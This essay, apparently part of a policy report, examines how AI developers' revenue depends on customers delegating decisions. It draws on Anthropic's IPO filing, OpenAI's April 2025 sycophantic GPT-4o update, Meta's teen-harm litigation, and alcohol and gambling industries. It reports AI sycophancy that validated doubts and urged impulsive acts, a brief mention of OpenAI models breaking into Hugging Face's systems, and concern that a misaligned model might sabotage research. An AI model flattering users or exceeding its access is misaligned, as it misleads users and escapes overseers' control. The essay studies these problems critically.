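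Existing customers account for much of the growth. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from just over 950 a year before. EconoTimes reports that about 250 had brought in at least $10 million. Lorica cites a net revenue retention of 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. He attributes this to customers who started small and expanded.

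None of these figures measures delegation itself. Revenue grows whether a programmer asks Claude fifty questions about a bug or lets it rewrite the program overnight. Rijo notes that office workers who don't write code still spend little, under $75 a month on average among users of Anthropic's business product. Much of the revenue therefore probably comes from programming, and a company that delegates its code may still decide for itself what the code is for.

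Anthropic wants to sell far more to other office workers. In its filing, it cites the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers produce each year. Its revenue run rate is about 0.2 per cent of that. Lorica rightly cautions that the value of this work is not the same as the revenue available to AI companies. Still, a company that measures its market by the value of knowledge work has a reason to hope that models will do more of it.

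The incentive may not be equally strong for every developer. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that earns most of its money from advertising, whereas Anthropic has no advertising business, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A company that sells advertisements can profit from a user's attention whether or not the user delegates anything, so a fall in delegation would hurt it less.

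### Delegation as a sign of progress

OpenAI made autonomy part of its goal long before it sold agents. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns what the systems can do, so OpenAI could in principle meet it before anyone delegated a decision to them. But once a system outperforms people at most paid work, employers have to justify the cost of keeping people in charge of that work.

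Anthropic uses friendlier language for a similar product. It calls its agents "Virtual Collaborators" and describes them as working alongside people on complex, multi-step tasks. One of them, Claude Cowork, can read files, operate other programs and carry out a whole business process. Anthropic released an early version in January 2026 and told investors that customers had adopted it faster than they adopted its coding agent, Claude Code, at the same stage.

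In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot. Users can now go from a simple question to a complex task "in the same conversation", according to the filing, as quoted by Rijo. This is convenient, but it also removes a point where a manager might have stopped to think. At the furniture maker, someone had to decide to install a purchasing agent. With the merged product, the buyer could ask which supplier looks cheapest and then immediately tell Claude to place the order.

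Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude. In the consumer chatbot, automation led by 49 per cent of conversations to 47 in August 2025, but by November augmentation led by 52 per cent to 45. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, automation made up 77 per cent of use in August 2025. Businesses that pay by use provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

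Those counts date from before Cowork, so they probably understate how much people delegate now. A request to tidy a spreadsheet also counts the same as a request to choose whom to fire, so a rising share of automation would show that people were handing over more tasks, but not how much authority they were handing over.

In a study of agents published in February 2026, Anthropic found that the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as people learning to stop approving every action and instead watch for when they need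 to step in.

This is good evidence that more delegation does not always mean less control. A programmer who interrupts at the right moment may supervise better than one who clicks "approve" two hundred times. But programmers have an advantage over caseworkers because they can often see faulty code fail. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claimant, the claimant may give up without appealing, and then no one in the office would know when to interrupt.

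Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The study is cautious about this and recommends better monitoring of agents after release, but the people who sell the product may see the unused autonomy as unmet demand. Anthropic could reasonably treat a longer unattended run as a technical achievement, a sign of users' trust and a source of income, and it could not tell from the measurement when the trend toward longer runs had gone too far.

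### The risks that investors hear about

In its filing, Anthropic treats a fall in use as a serious danger to the business. It has promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power, and many of its customers can cut their spending at little or no notice. In a passage that Kahn quotes, Anthropic says "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. By November, its purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of the end of September.

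Those promises make restraint expensive for Anthropic. If customers used a fifth less of everything, its run rate would fall from $81 billion to about $65 billion, less than the commitments due that year. Anthropic could survive this for a while: *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its cash at about $131 billion even before the share sale. But the company could not easily cut its bills, because some of its contracts require it to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it.

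Customers may limit how much they delegate to AI because of its cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 per cent of respondents said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. Sam Altman called the worry about AI's cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Concern about cost could slow delegation more effectively than any safety team, but it would protect human judgement only where that was cheaper than AI.

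The filing also covers dangers to the public, some of them close to the dangers of societal delegation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports warnings that highly autonomous AI systems could do great harm without human intervention, and that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. Anthropic also describes its own delegation to Claude as a business risk. It warns that it could lose track of its own operations as Claude writes more of its code and does more of its research, including safety research. Its main concern, as in its safety policy, is that a misaligned model might sabotage the work.

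Commentators mostly treat customers' overreliance on AI as a purchasing problem. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, takes the filing as a reminder that firms should avoid depending on a single AI supplier. The risks Rijo lists include invented answers, changing usage limits and the withdrawal of older models on which customers have built their routines. Losing a model would hit the furniture maker hard, because it no longer has a buyer. A second supplier would solve its immediate problem, but AI would still make just as many of its decisions.

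Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The criticism is a little unfair because the filing is meant for investors, but the gap is real. Securities law requires a company to explain how losing customers could hurt its shareholders, but the company doesn't have to publish a comparable document on how gaining customers could hurt society.

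### A simple model of revenue and harm

A rough model, offered only as an illustration, shows why a safety team can win some arguments about harm and would struggle to win one about delegation. Let *D* be the number of decisions that customers delegate to a developer's models in a year. Let *p* be the developer's revenue per decision and *h* the average harm to society per decision, priced in dollars for convenience. Then:

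- revenue = *p* × *D*
- harm = *h* × *D*

A safety team can reduce harm by lowering *h*, for example by training the model to make fewer mistakes or flag doubtful cases. This costs money but doesn't change revenue, *p* × *D*. The team can also reduce harm by lowering *D*, but revenue then falls in the same proportion.

Suppose that *D* is 10 billion decisions, *p* is $1 and *h* is 10 cents. The developer earns $10 billion and society bears $1 billion of harm. People also send the model one million queries about making weapons. These bring in $1 each, but their expected harm averages $200, because a very small number could contribute to a disaster. The developer could avoid the same amount of harm in three ways.

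| Measure | Harm avoided | Cost to the developer | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all weapons queries | $200 million | $1 million in lost sales | 0.01% |
| Lower the harm per decision by a fifth | $200 million | $50 million for research and computing | None |
| Lower delegation by a fifth | $200 million | $2 billion in lost sales | 20% |

The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of detecting weapons queries. It is meant to illustrate the ratio between costs. For the same benefit to society, cutting delegation costs this developer 2,000 times as much in sales as refusing weapons queries. An executive could therefore readily approve the first two measures without being especially virtuous, and could reject the third while caring a good deal about the harm.

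Real rules against misuse can cost much more than 0.01 per cent. Lorica reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers whom it later found to have broken its usage policies or commercial terms. That share of the September quarter's revenue would be roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion. The figure covers both dangerous uses and ordinary breaches of contract, and questions about weapons are presumably a tiny part of it. It still suggests that a developer can tolerate rules that put a noticeable share of sales at risk, as long as the customers concerned have broken them, which the benefits office has not.

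Lowering *D* also saves the developer some money, because it has fewer tokens to process. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Even if it saved the full 15 cents on each dollar of lost sales, it would still lose 85 cents.

### Where the model goes wrong

The biggest omission is the good that delegation does. Let *b* be the benefit of a decision to the customer and anyone else who gains from it, before subtracting what the customer pays. If *b* is $3 and *h* is 10 cents, cutting delegation by a fifth would avoid $200 million of harm but lose $6 billion of benefits. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, society gains from less delegation only where *h* is greater than *b*. The developer loses *p* whether society gains or not, so it cannot learn from its accounts whether less delegation is better for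 society.

Harm may also depend more on which decisions people delegate than on how many. Suppose that 2 per cent of the 10 billion decisions, such as those about benefits, prison and military targets, cause 90 per cent of the harm. A developer that stopped selling those decisions would give up $200 million in revenue and avoid $900 million of harm. That is far more harm avoided per dollar of lost revenue than an across-the-board cut would achieve, and it is probably the most useful correction to the model. However, someone would have to identify those decisions, which a token count alone cannot do.

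Harm also does not have to rise in proportion to delegation. In the benefits office, each further batch of claims was harder to take back than the last. If harm grew with the square of *D*, cutting delegation by a fifth would reduce harm by 36 per cent instead of 20. That would strengthen the case for a limit, but the developer would lose the same amount of revenue.

Customers might pay more for tools that keep them in charge. If a developer could charge 25 per cent more for a system that kept a person involved in each important decision, it could sell a fifth fewer decisions without losing revenue. A hospital or a bank might well pay for records it can audit and for staff who can still overrule the system. Token use needn't fall either, since a user who works through a decision with an assistant can use more text than one who accepts the first answer. Anthropic already says in its filing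 that businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty.

But trust can raise *D* as well as *p*. If a safety team lowers the harm per decision from 10 cents to 8, and customers respond by delegating 25 per cent more, total harm returns to $1 billion while revenue rises to $12.5 billion.

A single developer that turned decisions away would also prevent less harm than the table implies if its customers went to rivals. If rivals took on nine-tenths of those decisions and caused as much harm with each, the developer would give up $2 billion to avoid only $20 million of harm. This is less of a problem when a developer refuses weapons queries, because the leading developers all restrict them.

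Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives its directors room to accept a loss. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, which may be tact towards investors or a sign that its priorities are changing.

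Anthropic has accepted such a cost at least once, by refusing to let the US government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic could refuse these uses because it could name the decisions it objected to. A developer has no such obvious point at which to refuse when a council wants help with its next thousand planning applications.

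## What happens inside companies when less harm means less use

No frontier developer appears to have faced an explicit choice between selling AI that makes more decisions for people and protecting human influence. But OpenAI, Meta, drinks companies and bookmakers have all dealt with harm from people using their products heavily or trusting them too much. At OpenAI and Meta, staff noticed signs of trouble early, and their warnings had the most effect once people outside the company could impose consequences for ignoring them.

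### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

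The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs up or down in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, as had each of the ten releases at the benefits office.

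The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Staff called this version HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

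The doubts came from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and tested new versions by hand. A member told the newspaper that HH had felt off to the team because it was too keen to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the testers had an impression to weigh against the product team's figures.

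OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI does not say who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by then his team treated the share of users who returned each day or week as an important measure of success. Acting on the testers' concerns would have delayed the update and perhaps led to a version that fewer people came back to.

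Users outside the test group complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday night, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had listed it as a behaviour to avoid and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the process either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

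OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when its only evidence was indirect measurements or its testers' judgement. This was a substantial concession, and it means the difficulty of measuring delegation is a weaker excuse than the Preparedness Framework makes it seem. But the promise covers only how a model behaves, so it would not apply to the model at the benefits office, which behaves well.

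In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post written just after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which users may tire of, but not with a buyer who has let an agent choose the timber for three years and is still happy with the arrangement.

### After the rollback

OpenAI removed the version that had embarrassed it and restored an earlier one, called GG, which was also too flattering, though less so. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it.

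The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The parents of one, a Californian teenager named Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five lawsuits over deaths. Reporters cannot tell from such cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI could not easily find out either, because its investigators had been searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse, not distress.

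OpenAI had some evidence about heavy use. In late 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. They expected that the chatbot's new humanlike voice might affect wellbeing, but found that it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more, so the finding does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But because OpenAI wanted people to return every day, the finding gave it a reason to investigate further.

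The safety staff eventually got much of what they wanted. GPT-5, which became the default model in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford lab helped compare the two models, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

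Some users found the safer model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would make ChatGPT friendlier again, with a choice of personalities. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

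OpenAI responds that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. This may often be true, and a company can raise daily use by fixing bugs or improving search results. But daily use also rises when people become dependent, and the two causes cannot be told apart by counting returning users. Two months after the safety staff won the argument over one model, the company had a target that could push the next model in the opposite direction.

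### Meta's research and the fate of its proposals

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has studied its effects on users for much longer. Much of what outsiders know about this research comes from lawsuits by American states and school districts. The *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a key brief, quotes Meta's internal records. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations to help them win, so the brief is good evidence of what some staff wrote but weaker evidence of why Meta's leaders acted as they did.

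In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study in which people stopped using Facebook. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, a Reuters report, quotes the finding that people who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". According to the plaintiffs, Meta then called off further work and told staff that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the findings. Carrier Management (2025) reports that a staff member privately insisted the conclusions were valid.

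Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because people who know they are taking a break from Facebook may expect to feel better and report that they do. But a larger experiment, published that same year by economists led by Hunt Allcott, found that people who left Facebook for four weeks reported slightly higher wellbeing. If Meta doubted its first result, it could have run a better study.

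Staff outside Project Mercury proposed making teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily find and contact them. The change was meant to prevent unwanted contact rather than heavy use, but it would still have reduced use. *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an article in After Babel, a newsletter that campaigns against social media for children, uses the brief to trace what happened to the proposal. An early assessment warned that the change would "likely smash engagement", and Meta put it off. A year later, researchers came back with a more detailed plan called Smart Defaults. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year under the plan, and the leadership shelved it.

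Meta introduced Teen Accounts, with automatic protections, in 2024. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's earlier record by testifying that it had already restricted messages from adults to teenagers they weren't connected to and built systems to detect suspicious accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026). These measures probably protected some teenagers, but they mostly limited what strangers could do, so they reduced use less than a limit on teenagers' own accounts would have.

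Meta's optional tools show how a company can respond to concern about heavy use without reducing that use much. Instagram's Take a Break feature suggested that young users pause after a certain time. Michigan Public (2026) reported from the trial in Oakland, California, that, according to an internal document, 1.8 per cent of teenagers used the feature at one point. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". He considered the early figure irrelevant because Meta turned the feature on for all teenage accounts in late 2024. A lawyer for Colorado pointed out that the states had sued Meta the year before that change. SBS reported that Mosseri also admitted promoting new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing how few people had used them in early tests.

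The trial also showed that company lawyers changed how staff who studied the harm described it. MLex (2026) reported on a 2023 chat among members of Instagram's teen well-being team, who watched at least six company lawyers edit a set of their slides. The lawyers replaced a statement that teenagers and parents were worried about social media with one that they "care deeply" about it. One team member complained that a lawyer was "tearing apart some of our strongest slides". The edited slides would have given readers less reason to act, and the team could not stop the changes, although any company under investigation by several states would have lawyers check such a document.

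### How teenagers got a time limit

In August 2026, little more than a week into the trial, Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had just told the jury that the company cared about how often and how long people used its products, even when this hurt them. He explained that Meta earns nothing from people who stop using its apps, according to Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026).

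Unlike an optional reminder, the settlement restricts use by default. Users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor gets wide access to the company's information and may take concerns directly to the states. The judge signed the agreement the same day and gave Meta six months to make the changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

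Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, as saying that Mark Zuckerberg "saw the hammer coming down" in the trial evidence and in a bill before California's legislature. Steyer is a campaigner claiming a victory, but the timing supports his account, because Meta had added voluntary protections for years and accepted a firm limit on time only during a jury trial.

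Lost use may have been a bigger threat to Meta than the payments. Meta will pay up to about $17.1 billion over ten years, and the average yearly payment is less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It could well lose more than that if teenagers, and the adults they become, spend fewer hours on its platforms.

Competition also limited what the states could get. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that when teenagers reach a limit on one app "they simply move to another". Meta therefore agreed to a stricter one-hour limit only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. According to States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), about 30 per cent of the payment also depends on those two companies joining and paying the states billions of dollars themselves, which gives the states a financial reason to pursue them. Keller (2026),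 in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, writes that she has found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its competitors. She also objects that the public had no real chance to challenge terms that affect privacy and free expression.

So far Meta's rivals have not matched it. *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company had invested heavily in its own protections for young people and would continue to. TikTok settled with Alabama a month after Meta's deal, but Keller considers its product commitments fairly weak by comparison. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reported in late November that researchers think Meta's limits will work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat adopt them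 too. Meta has an obvious interest in this argument, but the researchers make it as well, and it would apply equally to an AI developer whose customers can switch to another model in an afternoon.

### Alcohol and gambling

Drinks companies and bookmakers have faced the same conflict for much longer, and researchers have quantified it. In 2018, Aveek Bhattacharya and co-authors used surveys of drinking and spending to estimate how much of the alcohol industry's revenue in England came from people who drank more than the official guideline of 14 units a week, about six pints of ordinary beer. These people made up about a quarter of the population and provided 68 per cent of revenue. The 4 per cent of the population who drank at the most harmful levels provided 23 per cent.

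If everyone had kept to the guideline, the industry would have lost 38 per cent of its revenue, or about £13 billion a year. The loss is smaller than 68 per cent because heavy drinkers would still have bought their 14 units. To make up for it, companies would have had to raise prices by about 60 per cent without losing any more sales. People tend to under-report their drinking, so the exact shares are uncertain, but under any plausible correction the industry would still lose revenue if everyone drank moderately.

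Gambling companies seem to depend even more on a small group. In 2020, a House of Lords committee reported that the British industry made 60 per cent of its profits from the 5 per cent of people who had a gambling problem or were at risk of developing one. This figure is rougher than the one for alcohol because bookmakers' accounts do not record who has a problem. If it is nearly right, a department that cured its company's problem gamblers would eliminate much of the company's profit.

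Both industries pay for programmes that encourage customers to be responsible, but the evidence that these reduce consumption is poor. Melissa Mialon and Jim McCambridge reviewed studies of the alcohol industry's social responsibility schemes in 2018 and found no robust evidence that they reduced harmful drinking. In England, drinks companies made voluntary pledges under the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a government scheme that began in 2011. Cécile Knai and co-authors found that companies were already doing most of what they reported, or would probably have done it anyway. Companies mostly pledged to provide information and labelling rather than to raise prices or restrict sales, which are measures with stronger evidence.

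British bookmakers promoted the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", at first with "fun" in much larger letters than the rest. Philip Newall and co-authors tested it in a 2022 online experiment in which people could bet real money, and found no sign that it made them bet less. A slogan might still slowly affect attitudes in ways an experiment would miss. But the industry had chosen a message that left each decision to the gambler, and it had almost nothing to lose financially if the message failed.

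The British government achieved more by changing the product. In April 2019 it cut the maximum stake per play on fixed-odds betting terminals, which are fast electronic games in betting shops, from £100 to £2. Bookmakers had warned that this would close shops, and William Hill soon announced plans to close about 700. The limit applied to every bookmaker, so none could win customers from its rivals by keeping the higher stakes.

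### Companies that gave up profitable use

Staff sometimes win these disputes, and one of the clearest cases was at OpenAI. In 2020 the company was selling access to its models to Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some said they relied on them to manage depression or suicidal feelings, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology responded to questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought the arrangement was risky, but their opponents said that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

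OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The newspaper does not report who made the decision or how much revenue OpenAI gave up. But Replika was one customer, and OpenAI could write a rule that specified the kind of use it was banning. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and OpenAI had no mass-market product that depended on people coming back. By October 2025 it had such a product and was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with it.

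Facebook also once deliberately reduced how much people used it. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2018 that the company had begun showing fewer viral videos, which had reduced time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. He argued that time spent with friends and family was better for people and would make the business stronger in the long run. Facebook was then under heavy public criticism over the 2016 American election, and its revenue was growing fast enough to absorb the loss. Facebook seems to have been able to make the change because Zuckerberg controlled the company and thought the lost minutes were worth little.

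The pharmacy chain CVS went further when it stopped selling cigarettes in 2014. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, less than 2 per cent of its total, and hoped to gain more as a trusted partner of hospitals and health insurers. CVS could end tobacco sales because they were a sideline, whereas a cigarette manufacturer could not have done so and stayed in business.

In each of these cases the company gave up a marginal part of its business, far less than the 38 per cent of revenue that the alcohol industry would have lost in England if drinkers had followed official advice. A limit on a few named decisions, such as those about prison sentences, therefore looks much more achievable for AI developers than a general slowdown in delegation.

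### From harmed users to lost influence

Several lessons carry over to AI developers. Users' approval is a poor guard against harm, as shown by the flattering version of ChatGPT and the disempowering conversations that Claude's users rated above average. Optional protections also reach few people. If a developer offers benefits offices a setting that sends one claim in twenty back to a caseworker, Take a Break suggests that few will switch it on. If the setting is on by default, some managers won't bother to turn it off.

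Revenue is also structured similarly in some ways. In the previous section's model of revenue and harm, cutting delegation by a fifth costs a developer a fifth of its sales, and the alcohol figures show that a real industry can lose about that much. Anthropic also earns a great deal from its heaviest users. Its 250 or so largest customers paid it at least $2.5 billion over a year.

But how much a customer uses Claude is a weaker guide to harm than how much a person drinks. A software firm may use it heavily and check the code carefully, while a small council may spend very little and let a model decide who gets housing. Bhattacharya and co-authors could calculate the alcohol revenue at stake because doctors had set a guideline of 14 units a week. No comparable guideline exists for how many decisions an institution can safely hand over, so a developer cannot calculate what share of its revenue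 comes from customers who hand over too many.

Businesses also have more bargaining power than teenagers. A bank can negotiate its contract, pay for an audit and tell its supplier that it wants staff to review every refused loan. If enough large customers asked for this, a developer would have a commercial reason to provide it. Instagram had no such reason when teenagers needed a time limit. But a bank will ask only for what protects itself, and it has no reason to worry that all the other banks have also stopped training people who can judge a loan.

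The greatest difference is who can complain. In each of these cases, somebody could point to a person who had been hurt and a product that had played a part. Users who disliked the flattery could post examples of it within hours, and OpenAI could restore an older model within days. Adam Raine's parents could sue over their son's death. The states could add up the harm to millions of teenagers and accuse Meta of misleading the public about it, and the lawsuits made public documents that Meta's researchers could not have published themselves.

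A claimant whom the benefits office wrongly refuses can appeal too, and may win her money. But her case would be about one mistake, and the office could truthfully answer that it makes fewer mistakes than it used to. She could not sue over the office having too few caseworkers left to do without the model, since she would struggle to show that the shortage had harmed her. The state sued Meta on behalf of its teenagers, but in her case it would be defending the software it had bought.

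## Whether a team inside a developer could own the risk

A claimant cannot easily sue a benefits office for losing the ability to manage without AI, so somebody else would have to notice the loss and act on it. A developer could give that job to its own staff. Under the ISO vocabulary, they would need both accountability for the risk and the authority to manage it. Because delegation spreads through many companies and customers at once, an owner of this risk would have to pass four tests:

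- Information: can it see how much society has delegated?
- Authority: can it limit or reshape a product?
- Independence: can it recommend slower growth without endangering its own pay or survival?
- Reach: can it affect what rivals and customers do?

### A delegation team at work

Suppose a developer hires ten people to be responsible for society's delegation of decisions to AI. They could see their own company's share of the benefits office's claims, but they would have to ask the office about the rest. The team would therefore know its own company's products well but have poor information about society.

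The team would have authority only if executives gave it some, and no developer is known to have given any to its societal-impact staff. Executives can restrain themselves when they are worried enough, as OpenAI's did when they paused some training over the risk of hacking. But a developer has authority only over its product. For example, the team could have the model send every hundredth claim to a person, but the office using it could still lay off the people who knew how to decide claims.

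Independence is harder to arrange. Staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, so a team that persuaded its employer to sell less would make its members poorer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is an extreme case because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* notes that this stake makes it impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he works. Outsiders therefore cannot take a reassuring conclusion on trust, although the stake doesn't show that his judgement is wrong, and he argues that there is a great deal of useful safety work to do inside a developer.

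Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks one company's example can influence others considerably. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

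Recent events partly support him. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and by mid-November both companies had evaluators or agreements in place. However, OpenAI was also under pressure after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a practice that loses a company few sales is easy to copy. If Anthropic limited how many decisions a customer could automate, its rivals could advertise that they had no such limit.

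### Why developers might decline the job

Developers can argue that society's delegation of decisions to AI needs remedies they cannot supply, which is partly why Google DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their approach to safety. A legislature can give citizens a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, and a professional body can require loan officers to keep in practice. A developer can do neither, and any rules it set would cover only its own customers.

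Even if a developer could impose limits, people might reasonably object. A council that automates its planning decisions answers to voters, unlike the developer. If the developer barred a ministry from automating more than 30 per cent of its benefit claims, a private company would be deciding how an elected government runs a public service, which would itself take influence away from the public. Limits on how adults use AI in their own lives raise a similar problem, since a person who lets an assistant choose every meal may have thought about it and be content.

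The legitimacy objection is strong against caps and bans, but much weaker against publishing figures or choosing a product's initial settings. Somebody has to decide whether a claims-handling product ships with human review on or off, and no setting is neutral. A ministry that dislikes the developer's choice can change the setting.

Developers also say that restraint by one company would move customers to another. Anthropic makes a similar argument about catastrophic risk, though not about delegation. In earlier versions of its scaling policy, it implied that it would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep their risk acceptable, but it dropped that language in February 2026. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from more demanding ones it recommends to the whole industry. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following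 them unilaterally". It has also made commitments that take effect only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause on marginal risk, the danger that one model adds to what already exists. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly what it is doing and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

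These provisions make sense for a hacking tool that criminals can already get elsewhere, but applying the same reasoning to delegation would leave nobody responsible for most of the harm. If one of the benefits office's five suppliers withdrew and the others took over nine-tenths of its work, AI's share of the claims would fall only from 50 per cent to 49. Each supplier could truthfully report that it added one percentage point. Together, the five reports would account for five points and omit the other 45.

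GovAI's analysts accept that the collective-action problem is real, but they argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and slower development overall. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already argued that a slower pace would give society more time for public deliberation. None of the five directly concerns how much customers delegate to AI, although auditing could include a duty to report it.

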